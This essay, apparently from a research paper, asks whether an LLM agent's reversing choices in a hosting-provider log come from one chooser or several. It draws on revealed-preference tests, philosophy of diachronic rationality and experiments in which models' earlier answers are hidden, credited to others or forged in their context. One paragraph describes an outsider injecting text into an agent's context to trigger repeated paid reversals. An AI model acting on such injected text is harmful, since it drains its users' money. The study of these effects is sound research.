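That match is weak evidence. Of the 64 possible logs, 10 fit two selves only if the border is at the midpoint, so an agent choosing by coin flip would produce such a log about one time in six. The share of random logs that would pass the test also depends on when the tester chose the border. It is 56% if the tester decided beforehand that a note like this one would start a new self, and 75% if the tester looked for the break first and then noticed the note. Rerunning the agent from the same contexts can show that it wasn't choosing at random, but the test would still pass the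 same share of random logs.

An agent without preferences could also choose by label or position instead of flipping a coin. Buchanan and Foster found that many models strongly favour one letter when the options are otherwise identical. If the hosting agent saw the pairs in the order shown in the log, always picking the first option listed would give A, B and A, which were its first three choices. Such an agent would look perfectly consistent, so a tester should vary the order.

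Twelve choices make a far better test than six. With the border fixed at the note, fewer than 1% of random logs would pass. But extra choices between pairs don't help if the selves can alternate freely. One self with the ranking A, B, C and another with the reverse ranking, C, B, A, can explain any pick from any pair, however many providers there are. The tester needs longer menus to limit such selves. Suppose an agent picks A from {A, B, C}, B from {A, B, C, D} and C from {A, B, C, E}. All three picks are on all three menus, so no ranking can explain more than one of these choices, and two selves can't produce this record even if they alternate.

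With many episodes, a tester can check whether an extra self improves the fit enough to justify the freedom it adds to the theory. In 1991, Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of actual records that fit it minus the share of all possible records that would fit it. Suppose 60% of six-choice episodes fit one ordering and 80% fit two selves with the border at the midpoint. One ordering scores $0.60 - 0.09 = 0.51$, and two selves score $0.80 - 0.56 = 0.24$. Adding the second self explains more episodes, but the increase is smaller than we should expect from the extra freedom alone.

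### Finding the smallest number

Six choices are easy to check by hand, but the smallest number of orderings can be very hard to find in a longer log. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that deciding whether $K$ orderings are enough is *NP-complete* when the collection of menus is arbitrary. Checking a proposed set of orderings is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

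Their proof turns a known hard problem into a problem about menus. The known problem is like seating a dinner party at as few tables as possible when everyone at a table must know everyone else there. Each guest gets a menu listing that guest and everyone they don't know, and the agent picks that guest from it. If Ann and Ben are strangers, the agent picks Ann over Ben from her menu and Ben over Ann from his, so the two choices need different orderings. If several guests all know one another, none of them appears on another's menu, so one ordering that puts them all at the top explains the agent's choices from all their menus. The smallest number of orderings that can explain every choice is therefore the smallest number of tables.

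The problem is easier, relative to the amount of data, if the tester has seen a choice from every possible menu. But twenty providers give more than a million menus, and an agent's log contains only a tiny, haphazard selection of them, which is the hard case.

The hardness comes from letting selves return, as in Schelling's account of dieters. If each self makes one unbroken run of choices, the tester can read the log from the beginning, extend the current self until the next choice would contradict it, and then start a new one. This always gives the smallest number of selves, because a consistent run stays consistent when choices are dropped from its start, so starting a new self early never helps. In the hosting log, the new self starts at choice 4. Limiting selves to unbroken runs makes the test stricter and the calculation easier, but the tester can no longer describe an agent that goes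 back to its old ranking when the note disappears.

### Two agents in a fixed order

Echenique and Tserenjigmid assume two selves that move in a fixed order. The first chooses $x$, and the second sees $x$ and then chooses $y$. Each has its own ranking of the complete outcomes $(x, y)$. The tester has only on-path data, which here are the set of available outcomes and the outcome that resulted.

The second agent always chooses the continuation it likes best, given $x$. Call that continuation $r(x)$, and let $B$ be the set of available outcomes. A naive first agent finds its favourite outcome in $B$ and makes the first move towards it, as though the second agent would do the rest. A sophisticated first agent predicts $r(x)$ for every possible first move and compares the results:

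$$\text{naive: } (x, \hat{y}) \text{ is best in } B \text{ by } \succ_1 \text{ for some } \hat{y}; \qquad \text{sophisticated: } (x, r(x)) \succ_1 (x', r(x')) \text{ for every other } x'.$$

Echenique and Tserenjigmid characterize the data that each kind of pair can produce. In the simplest case, there are finitely many outcomes and no ties. For the second agent, the tester compares only continuations of the same first move. If that agent chose $y$ after $x$ when $y'$ was available, it ranks $(x, y)$ above $(x, y')$, and these comparisons must not form a cycle.

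If the first agent is naive, every group of observations must include at least one where some outcome $(x, y)$ was available such that the agent chose $x$ every time that outcome was available. The agent's favourite outcome in the group meets this condition, because a naive agent pursues its favourite wherever it can. The condition is also sufficient, because the tester can then build a ranking that explains every observation. The tester ranks that outcome first, sets aside the observations in which it was available, and repeats with the rest until none remain.

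A sophisticated first agent responds to what it expects the second agent to do, so the tester has to fill in a continuation for every first move that the first agent rejected. The pair passes if some choice of continuations gives both agents rankings without cycles. If a first move allows only one continuation, the tester has nothing to fill in.

Suppose one step of an agent opens an account with provider A or B, and the next step signs a contract. B sells only monthly contracts, while the contracts A offers vary from episode to episode. The opening step prefers A with a yearly contract to B, and B to A with a monthly contract. The signing step prefers a monthly contract with A to a yearly one.

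| Contracts that A sells | Naive pair | Sophisticated pair | Neither pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly and yearly | A, monthly | B | A, monthly |
| Monthly only | B | B | B |
| Yearly only | A, yearly | A, yearly | B |

When A sells both contracts, the naive opening step chooses A, hoping for a yearly contract, but the signing step takes the monthly one. The sophisticated opening step predicts this and chooses B. Both records violate WARP if we attribute them to a single chooser. In the naive record, A with a monthly contract is chosen over B in the first row, but B is chosen over it in the second. In the sophisticated record, B is chosen in the first row although A with a yearly contract was available, but A with a yearly contract is chosen over B in the third.

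No naive or sophisticated pair can produce the record in the last column, whatever its preferences. In the second row, each first move leads to only one outcome, so the opening step must prefer B to A with a monthly contract. By the same reasoning, the third row shows that it prefers B to A with a yearly contract. B is therefore its favourite of the three outcomes, yet in the first row it chooses A. A naive opening step would have chosen B there, because it goes for its favourite. A sophisticated one would also have chosen B, because it would have known that A leads to a monthly contract, the one the signing step took, and it prefers B to that.

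These three situations allow 12 possible records. A single ranking can produce 5 of them, a naive pair 7 and a sophisticated pair 7. The 5 records that fit a single ranking also fit both kinds of pair, while 4 others fit only one kind and 3 fit neither. Allowing two selves makes the test easier to pass, but a record can still fail it, and the 4 records that fit only one kind of pair can show whether the first self foresaw what the second would do.

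Recording the first agent's plan may not help testers much if the agent learns something before it acts. Some choosers rank options along a line, liking them less the further they are from a favourite. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, an article in an American Economic Association journal, shows that without stronger assumptions, a tester can reject time consistency for such choosers only if the later ranking of some pair is always the reverse of the earlier one. Frequent reversals aren't enough. Suppose there is a 70% chance that B will turn out better than A by 1, and a 30% chance that A will turn out better by 10. An agent should plan on A, but it will switch to B in the 70% of episodes where it learns that B is better, without any conflict between its earlier and later preferences.

 

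In 2021, Blow, Browning and Crawford published a test for sophisticated consumers with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show that the test is too lax, because some data pass even though no such consumer could have produced them. The test requires the analyst to find a certain elasticity, a measure of responsiveness, but doesn't tie it to the utility function that is supposed to explain the data. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also consider a stricter version that does, and find that it is still too lax. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a sophisticated chooser made the choices.

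### When the first move is free text

Echenique and Tserenjigmid note that if the first agent never makes the same move twice, the axiom on the second agent is vacuous. Each first move is then followed by only one observed response, so the second agent's choices cannot contradict one another. To avoid this in the contract example, a tester can collect many episodes in which the opening step chose A and check whether the signing step treats A's contracts consistently.

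Most steps of a language-model agent write text that becomes part of what the next step reads, rather than choosing between two accounts. Suppose a note is 30 tokens long and each token has a 90% chance of matching the one in an earlier run. The whole note will match only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). Longer notes will almost never match, and hidden reasoning can differ even when the visible notes are identical. If every difference in wording counts as a different first move, the second agent can do anything and still pass the consistency test.

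The first agent, by contrast, can fail its test merely because the software samples words at random. If it writes two different notes in the same situation, it has made two different first moves from the same set of options, which no strict ranking of notes allows. Allowing ties avoids this, but if the tester treats all the notes as equally good, the first agent can't fail either.

A tester can get repeated first moves by sorting notes into a few types, such as "favours support", "favours low prices" and "neither". This assumes that the second agent responds only to a note's type. If it picks B after one note that favours support and A after another, it may be inconsistent, or it may have responded to the difference in wording. As with the description of options, the tester has to settle the types in advance, and whoever sorts the notes shouldn't see the choices that followed.

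Restricting the first move to a short list would be safer, for example by having the agent choose one of three prepared notes. This is less realistic, because an agent might react differently to a sentence it wrote itself. Another way is to save one note and replay the next step from it with different menus.

In the hosting log, whether the second self could have failed the test depends on what counts as the first move. If it is the note alone, choices 4, 5 and 6 all follow the same move. Two of the eight possible sets of picks would have formed a cycle, so the choices' agreement with the ranking B, C, A has some weight. But choice 5 also came after choice 4, and choice 6 came after both. If the first move includes everything in the context, no two of the three choices follow the same move, and the second self would have passed whatever it picked.

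## Whether earlier and later steps owe each other consistency

We can show that two selves could have produced a log without knowing whether anyone made a mistake. Two colleagues who disagree about hosting providers may both be reasonable, but a person who reverses a decision for no reason seems to have made a mistake. If an agent's steps are related the way colleagues are, the reversals in the hosting log may not be mistakes.

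### How to lose two dollars

Suppose the hosting agent can buy as well as recommend. The team has a contract with B, and the agent can switch to A, or back to B, for \$1 each time. Before the note the agent prefers A, so it pays \$1 to switch. After the note it prefers B, so it pays another \$1 to switch back. The team hasn't used either contract in the meantime, so it ends up with the same contract it started with and \$2 less.

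Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a *money pump*, and they use it to argue that the preferences behind the loss are irrational. For the hosting agent, the argument has six premises:

1. Before the note, the agent prefers A to B by more than \$1.
2. After the note, it prefers B to A by more than \$1.
3. It acts on its preferences both times, so it makes both swaps.
4. Both before and after the note, it would rather have B and the \$2 than B alone.
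5. One chooser made both swaps.
6. A chooser is irrational if its preferences lead it to an outcome that it ranks, throughout, below another outcome it could have had.

The first four premises could also be true of two employees with a shared budget. Suppose Ann prefers A, Ben prefers B, and Ben takes over from Ann at noon. Ann swaps in the morning, Ben swaps back in the afternoon, and both would rather have kept the \$2. Their employer might wish they had talked, but neither is irrational. Premise 5 excludes this case, and premise 6 depends on it because premise 6 applies only to a single chooser.

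Premise 6 is also too strong. If the agent had run a speed test between the swaps and found that B was faster, both swaps could have been sensible, even though the agent would still have lost the \$2. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, calls a loss of this general kind "diachronic misfortune" and points out that it isn't always irrational, since anyone who loses a reasonable bet suffers it.

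The first swap may also have been a reasonable bet. Suppose A is worth \$2 more than B to the earlier step, and a later step will swap back with probability $p$. Swapping gains \$1 if the later step keeps A and loses \$2 if it swaps back, so the average gain is $(1-p) - 2p = 1 - 3p$, which is positive when $p$ is below one third. The earlier step could therefore have been right to swap if it had no reason to expect the note, but it should have kept B if it expected the note.

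### Hedden's case for judging each moment separately

The best-known defence of someone who loses money this way comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden. His *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) describes a physicist called Fickle Frank, who believes one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but the same range of opinions among different people at a physics conference seems healthy. This contrast makes it seem that we should agree with our own past and future opinions in a way that we needn't agree with other people's.

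Hedden rejects that conclusion. His view, *time-slice rationality*, consists of two claims. The first is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time don't directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times. The past can matter only through its effect on your present state of mind, for example by leaving a memory. The second claim is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

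If the second claim is right, a step that reads "I chose A" should give it as much weight as "a colleague chose A". That may not be much. Hedden notes that two people's testimony usually counts for less if both got it from a common source, and the earlier step's choice is hardly independent, since that step worked from the same model weights and nearly the same text as the later one.

He supports the view with puzzles about personal identity. A woman enters a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. But if the Los Angeles duplicate learns something new, we can tell from her evidence what she ought to believe, without settling who she is. Duplicating a person is science fiction, but software can easily copy an agent's context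 and continue the episode twice. If each copy then receives a different email from the team, we can judge each copy's recommendation by what that copy has read, without deciding which one is the original.

His other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from your own perspective, which consists of your present mental state. He borrows a story about a traveller to Shangri-La, whose guardians toss a coin to decide whether the traveller goes by the mountains or by the sea. Travellers who go by the sea have their memory of the journey replaced, on arrival, with a memory of the mountains. A traveller who went by the mountains was certain of the route on the way, but should be only 50% sure on arrival, despite having learned nothing new, because the memory would be the same either way. An agent is in a similar position after compaction, because a step can't be expected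 to honour a conclusion once the software has removed the evidence for it.

### The loss as a prisoner's dilemma

Hedden discusses a version of the exploitation argument that concerns bets and beliefs. In his example, a person violates the standard rule for updating beliefs, and a bookmaker offers them three bets at two different times. Each bet looks fair or better when the person accepts it, but together they guarantee a loss of \$5, with only a cent or two in return. Hedden replies that the argument assumes what it has to prove. Everyone agrees that several people can each act rationally and produce a result they all dislike. Anyone who says this can't happen to the stages of one person has already assumed that those stages are not like separate people.

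He compares the person's earlier and later selves to the two prisoners in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The two swaps don't quite fit, because the earlier step would do better to keep B if it knew the later one would swap back. To make them fit, suppose the team splits its traffic equally between A and B, and each step can spend \$1 of the team's money to move a tenth of the traffic to the provider it prefers. Each step thinks this move gains the team \$1.50 and the opposite move costs it \$1.50.

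| Who pays | Result in the earlier step's view | Result in the later step's view |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the earlier step | +\$0.50 | −\$2.50 |
| Only the later step | −\$2.50 | +\$0.50 |
| Both | −\$2.00 | −\$2.00 |

Each step does better by paying, whatever the other does. So both pay, their moves cancel out, and the team loses \$2. Even perfect foresight wouldn't prevent this, but the earlier step could by revoking the later step's access to the budget. If the earlier step knew it could do that, failing to do so would be a mistake at that moment, so it would count as irrational under time-slice rationality.

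Unlike the prisoners, who don't care about each other, people normally care about their future selves. Hedden answers that this concern is one of a person's present preferences and doesn't justify an extra rule against exploitable behaviour. In his betting example, the two selves want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. The same is true of the two steps in the table if both want what is best for the team.

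He also denies that we can rescue the argument by calling the whole sequence of actions irrational. He thinks the rational "ought" applies to decisions made at a moment rather than to sequences, because carrying out a sequence requires the cooperation of later selves. On this view, we can ask whether each swap was a mistake, but not whether swapping and then swapping back was a further mistake.

### Why Fickle Frank is still at fault

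Hedden still wants to say that Frank is irrational. He does so by arguing that any given body of evidence supports exactly one state of opinion, a principle he calls *Uniqueness*. In the simplest version, there is one rational starting probability function $P$, and someone whose total evidence at time $t$ is $E_t$ should believe each claim $H$ to the degree

$$P(H \mid E_t).$$

The formula doesn't refer to earlier beliefs, but someone who follows it at every moment will have stable opinions as long as the evidence is stable. Frank's opinions change while his evidence stays the same, so most of them must be wrong.

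Let $d$ be the number of dollars by which the hosting agent's evidence favours A over B as the team's provider, negative if it favours B. The first swap is right only if $d > 1$, and the second only if $d < -1$. If the evidence was the same both times, at least one swap was a mistake when the agent made it. The agent is then at fault within a step, even if its steps need not be consistent with each other. A consistency test can reveal that there was a mistake, but the tester has to look at the evidence to find out which swap was wrong.

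Many philosophers reject Uniqueness because they think reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence. The principle is even harder to accept for preferences, but according to Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* extends it to them, so that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational. A review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a student, "Capricious Carrie", who wants to be a doctor one day and a journalist the next, and may never finish a degree. Each day's wish fits her aim of getting a degree, so it is hard to find a moment at which she is irrational. The reviewer suggests that she may be rational but lack decisiveness, which is a trait of character.

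An agent with instructions is easier to judge than Carrie. If its task is to find the provider that best suits the team, it isn't free to prefer whichever it likes, and the remaining questions are mostly about evidence.

### Faults that no single moment contains

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants that what one should believe at a moment may depend only on one's state at that moment, but denies that this covers everything rationality requires. People can disobey the command "Don't move!" only over a period of time, because moving takes time. He thinks some rational requirements are similar, because they apply to processes such as reasoning.

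In one of his examples, a person reads some evidence and reasons her way to a belief. Lightning strikes a second person halfway through the same reasoning and makes her forget it. Another bolt puts a third person's brain into that halfway state, and she completes the reasoning from there. Together, the second person's first half and the third person's second half include every momentary state that the first person went through, but only the first person formed a belief in response to evidence.

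A tester could do something similar with text by letting the agent write the note itself in one episode and pasting the same note into another. If the later steps receive identical text, someone who judges only those steps has to judge them alike. Podgorski could also ask about the process that led from the note to the choice, which the agent carried out in full only in the first episode. In that episode it made a claim about the team without evidence and then acted on it. If it had written the note before choice 1 and preferred B from then on, there would have been no reversal and it would have passed every consistency test, but its reasoning would have been just as bad.

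Podgorski also argues that Uniqueness can't support Hedden's argument unless we can say what counts as evidence. If Frank's beliefs are part of his evidence, his evidence changes whenever he changes his mind, and his opinions no longer conflict with it. If only his present experience counts, he has too little evidence to justify most of what he believes. The hosting agent raises the same problem. If everything in its context counts as evidence, the note may justify the second swap. If only emails and tool results count, the note justifies nothing, but neither does a correct sum the agent worked out ten steps ago.

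Hedden found Podgorski's particular cases unpersuasive, but he allowed that there might be requirements on processes like reasoning, as long as they derive from requirements that hold at a time. On this view, a way of reasoning is good because it tends to produce better attitudes. The two positions therefore differ little in practice, since writing unsupported notes and trusting them is a bad way to reach correct recommendations.

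Three papers in a 2017 symposium on Hedden's book criticised the view: Döring and Eker's *Rationality, time and normativity*, Snedegar's *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, and a paper by Lenman. Hedden answered them in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman* (2017). Snedegar argues that there is at least one requirement on reasoning over time, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. For example, an agent might plan to move the team to a new provider by Friday without deciding who will copy the data. Leaving this open is no fault on Monday or Tuesday, but if no step ever decides, the plan fails. Snedegar also explores whether a requirement that applies at a single time could replace this one. One candidate is that each step should intend to settle the details in time, but every step in a series could intend this and still leave the details to the next.

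Lenman reports that, in the book, Hedden treats stable intentions much like a good memory. They are useful, but people who lack them are unfortunate, not irrational. Hedden also leaves reasoning largely outside the theory, because an ideal being might arrive at the right attitudes without it.

Lenman thinks this concedes too much. He imagines Professor Lucky, who forms beliefs and makes decisions at random and happens to get every one right. If only the result at each moment matters, she is perfectly rational, which is absurd. A language model that samples its answers could in principle be as lucky, and a tester who saw only the answers would find nothing wrong. Lenman adds that practical aims usually concern how things turn out over time. If a peace deal is better than continued war, it is good for people to prefer peace, but the point of preferring it is to end the war. Similarly, the team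 wants a server that works for years, and the hosting agent's preferences at choice 4 matter to the team only as a means to that goal.

### Why the second swap looks foolish

Doody takes no side on whether there are rational requirements across time. He asks why such requirements would seem to exist if they didn't, and compares two game shows. In the first, you put a \$50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday, then change your mind and take the box with a skiing holiday, so you lose the voucher. In the second, a die roll determines which of two boxes contains the holiday you want. You put the voucher in the likelier box, learn that the holiday is in the other one, and take that one instead. Both times you would have done better to put the voucher in the box you later took, but only the first case looks irrational.

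His explanation is that in the first case you could have hidden your change of mind. If you had taken the beach holiday, you could have told a story in which you knew what you wanted and everything went to plan. In the second case, you could not have hidden the lost bet. People depend on others to cooperate with them, so they learn to want a flattering and believable story about themselves, partly because fickle people make unpredictable teammates. Once you have that desire, ignoring it when you choose is a mistake, and this makes it look as if there were a rule about consistency over time.

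The account correctly predicts that the hosting agent's second swap will look foolish. The agent could have kept A, and nobody would have known that it had come to prefer B. But there is little reason to think that the agent itself wants a flattering story, even if it has learned from human writing to sound consistent. Doody warns against trusting our intuitions about creatures without our social nature. If he is right, part of our sense that the agent acted irrationally comes from a standard we apply to potential teammates.

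### Acting as one

Other philosophers think that a person's earlier and later stages do owe each other something, because acting requires it. Christine Korsgaard argues this in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Derek Parfit, whose work on identity also underlies Hedden's puzzles. She asks us to imagine that the two halves of a person's brain disagree and send contradictory orders to the limbs. Neither half gets what it wants. Because they share a body, they have to settle on one action, whether or not some deeper fact makes them one self. The same need arises between a person's earlier and later stages, because most things worth doing, such as having a career or a friendship, take time.

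She also thinks that people who deliberate have to see themselves as more than their strongest desire. They choose which desire to act on, and in doing so adopt a principle as their own.

The hosting agent meets part of the first condition, because its steps share a budget and tools, and the team can have only one main provider. The steps don't have to agree across six separate comparisons, but they do have to agree on a purchase, and the two swaps resemble contradictory orders to the same limb. Still, the steps may need unity without having it, just as a committee that has to issue one decision may reverse it every week. An agent also needs unity less than a person does, because the software can run several copies side by side and give each its own tools.

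It is much less clear that an agent adopts principles as its own. It might write "I will decide on price" and then do so at every later step. But if a model tends to continue a text the way it began, as Sinha and colleagues found with arithmetic errors, the agent could be imitating its earlier text. For Korsgaard, the agent would have to treat the sentence as a reason because it had settled the question, and its behaviour alone may not show whether it does.

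### Following a plan

Michael Bratman defends a weaker requirement. According to Bratman (2016), people cope with limited time and attention by making partial plans, which settle some questions about the future and provide a framework for thinking about the rest. Someone with a plan has to work out how to carry it out and rule out options that conflict with it. In an example from Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, Anna wakes up with a toothache and decides to see a dentist. She then shouldn't book anything else for the same time, and she should arrange a way to get there, such as a taxi. Bratman thinks plans should be stable as well as consistent and coherent, so that people don't reopen settled questions without good reason.

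An agent has similar limits. It can't consider everything in one step, and a long context costs money to process, so many agents start by writing a plan. To meet Bratman's conditions, the agent has to do more than keep the plan in its context and carry out the listed steps. Suppose it plans to move the team to A by Friday, using A's import tool, and the tool breaks. An agent that is only continuing a pattern might call the broken tool again, while one that is planning in Bratman's sense would look for another way to move the data by Friday and turn down any task that made this impossible. Today's agents can sometimes do this, and Bratman's account doesn't require the plan to be in a brain rather than a file.

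Bratman also distinguishes governing oneself from managing oneself. Ulysses, tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens, manages his later conduct but doesn't govern it while he strains at the ropes. Software that blocks the swap tool after the first purchase likewise saves the team \$1 without making the agent's plans any more stable.

The original hosting log contains no plan, so its reversals break none of these requirements. The two swaps may break one. If the agent bought A because it had decided that the team should use A, that decision settled the matter, and an unsupported note was not a good reason to reopen it. Bratman could count this as a fault in how the steps relate to each other. He would find no fault in an agent that swapped back because of a speed test.

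In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman asks why stability should be a requirement of rationality and not just a useful habit, and whether an agent who plans would still endorse such requirements on reflection. Hedden could agree with almost everything Bratman says about the benefits of stable plans, but they disagree about whether someone without such plans is irrational.

### The user's side of the account

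The team that pays for the agent doesn't have to settle that disagreement. Whether one chooser changed its mind, the agent treated "B after the note" as a new option, or one chooser undid what another had bought, the team is \$2 poorer and has the contract it started with. When a heater and an air conditioner run against each other in the same room, we call the system badly designed without asking whether it is irrational. The agent can be a faulty tool in the same sense, even if none of its steps was a mistake by its own standards.

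A later proposal by Hedden suits this attitude. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, he argues that there are vastly more agents than we usually notice, and that which ones are worth attending to depends on our purposes in calling things rational or irrational. The paper is about identity at a single time, but we can apply the idea to an episode. A researcher who wants to know how a model responds to a note has reason to examine each step. The team has reason to assess the whole system, including the software that controls what each step can read and buy, because the whole system is what it deals with.

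Whoever collects the \$1 fee could also increase the loss if they can get text into the agent's context that triggers new notes. Fifty round trips would cost the team \$100. The team could protect itself by having the software refuse any paid reversal unless the agent cites an email or tool result that arrived after the earlier purchase. This would work whether the episode has one chooser or many.

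But the rule would sometimes cost more than it saved. Suppose the evidence had favoured B by \$20 all along, so the first swap was the mistake. Swapping back for \$1 would then be the agent's best choice, even if its only reason were an unsupported note, and a rule that prevented it would leave the team \$19 worse off. An agent that chose A at every step would satisfy WARP but do just as badly.

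## Experiments that can tell the readings apart

An experimenter can return a language model to an earlier point in an episode, change what it reads there and let it continue. This method can test the three readings if each is definite enough to yield a prediction.

### Five interventions

Suppose an agent has to recommend A or B, which cost the same, and in a fresh context it picks each about half the time. Once it has picked one, it keeps recommending it even after the other becomes \$5 cheaper. An agent with a fresh context would recommend the cheaper one.

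On the first reading, picking a provider made the agent like that provider more. On the second, the agent likes both providers as much as before, but it can now also stand by its earlier recommendation, and it values doing so in itself. On the third, the later step is a different chooser, which treats the recorded pick as it would a colleague's advice.

| Intervention | Preferences changed | Options changed | Different chooser |
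|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the first pick | Takes the cheaper provider | Takes the cheaper provider | Takes the cheaper provider |
| Credit it to another model | Takes the cheaper provider | Takes the cheaper provider | Sticks with the pick |
| Replace it with the opposite pick | Sticks with the false pick | Sticks with the false pick | Sticks with the false pick |
| Ask in advance what to do if the other provider becomes cheaper | "Take the cheaper one" | "Stick with the first pick" | "Take the cheaper one" |
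| Rerun after the other provider is picked first | Sticks with that provider | Sticks with that provider | Sticks with that provider |

Hiding the pick has the same result on every reading, because an agent with fixed weights can't stick to a pick that nothing in its context or the outside world reveals. Hiding it therefore only confirms that the record caused the shift. Replacing the pick and rerunning the episode tests whether the agent follows the record or a leaning it already had.

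Only two tests separate the readings: crediting the pick to another model, and asking the agent for its plan. If the agent's preferences changed, it will ignore a pick credited to another model and will plan to take the cheaper provider. If it faced different options, it will also ignore that pick, but will plan to stick with its own. If the later step is a different chooser, it will follow the credited pick, even though the earlier step planned to take the cheaper provider.

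Other versions of the readings make different predictions. For example, a defender of the first reading could say that any recorded pick makes the agent like the chosen provider more, no matter who made the pick. That would be a fair hypothesis if the defender stated it before the experiment.

### Whose answer it was

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) hid a model's earlier answers and credited them to another model. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. A second message either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described an adviser, supposedly another model with a stated accuracy, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed or gave no answer. Gemma then gave its final answer.

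Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Most of these changes followed disagreement from the adviser, which led Gemma to change 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. The effect of visibility alone is clearest when the adviser gave no answer. Gemma then never changed a visible answer, while the published averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues attribute such changes to random sampling and small differences in wording.

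When the experimenters told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size, it changed the answer in 31.3% of cases with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seeing the first answer made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the answer appeared to be its own.

A chooser that treated its earlier steps as colleagues would not behave this way. Another model's answer is at least some evidence about a city's latitude, whereas Gemma's own answer tells it nothing that it couldn't work out again. Nor does Gemma generally ignore other models. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma's answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, would allow. For example, if Gemma is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence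 should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%, so Gemma would switch to the adviser's answer.

The comparison has a flaw, though. The message that credited the first answer to another model included a warning that the model's accuracy was unknown, while the message about Gemma's own answer did not. That warning alone might have led Gemma to disregard the answer. A fairer test would describe both models' accuracy in the same words.

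Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it got right every time, and in some runs replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these false answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it did process the question again. But the task was so easy that we can infer little from the result about harder cases, where a model could still follow a false record because it can't reliably work out the answer.

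Another test used invented cities and listed 400 latitudes in the context, so Gemma didn't have to rely on what it had learned in training. It still changed visible answers less often than hidden ones (17.2% against 33.2%). This makes it unlikely that Gemma kept its answers only because text in its context influences it more than what it learned in training.

Three of the four other models were also more likely to keep an answer when it was visible. On average, the rate of changed answers was 16.7 percentage points higher with the answer hidden for Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 points higher for GPT-4o, while o1-preview changed 42.6% of hidden answers and 18.1% of visible ones. GPT-4o kept almost every visible answer when the adviser offered no answer, but when the adviser disagreed, it changed visible answers (83.8%) nearly as often as hidden ones (87.9%). The fourth, a small DeepSeek model, changed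 its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed, so Kumaran and colleagues didn't analyse it further. The results for these four models don't include the attribution test, so the most important finding rests on one small model.

That finding counts against the version of the third reading in which the later step treats the record as a colleague's advice, but it doesn't help us choose between the other two readings. Gemma's confidence in its first answer was about 0.21 higher when the answer was visible. Its belief may have changed, or it may have kept the same belief and preferred not to contradict itself. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probability that Gemma would give that answer, which would rise in either case.

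The questions are also about facts, such as a city's latitude, so a model that changes its answer has at most changed a belief, not a preference. Preferences might be more stable than such beliefs, or less stable because there is no right answer to return to.

### Forged records of preferences

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to preferences. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then forged text favouring one of the options, placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier answer, and let the model continue from there.

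When forged reasoning argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the forged position in 48.6% of cases, so even preferences that had survived seven rewordings gave way about half the time. However, the forged text contained arguments, such as praise for the polish of big-budget games, and so was more than a bare record. All eight models were much more likely to move away from forged text that opposed their preference than from forged text that supported it. This suggests they had some preference to return to and weren't just rejecting text that looked foreign.

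Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether someone had inserted the text. Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the forgeries that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text appeared, and never disowned text it had written. When the forged text was a complete earlier answer, Opus 4.5 resisted it without detecting the forgery in 28% of cases. When the forged text was the start of the current answer, Opus 4.5 detected the forgery but still followed it in 28% of cases.

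The second result is hard to explain by Opus 4.5's wish to stand by its own words, since it had no reason to stand by words it took to be someone else's. But the question about forgery came after the model had answered, and it may have recognised the forgery only when asked.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) left the record unchanged but made a false claim about it. Fifteen models compared pairs of AI-written responses and explained which they preferred. In the next message, Wu calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models could check the claim against their earlier answers, so the experiment partly tested whether they would read them. In a version with 50 people, who no longer had both responses in front of them, participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

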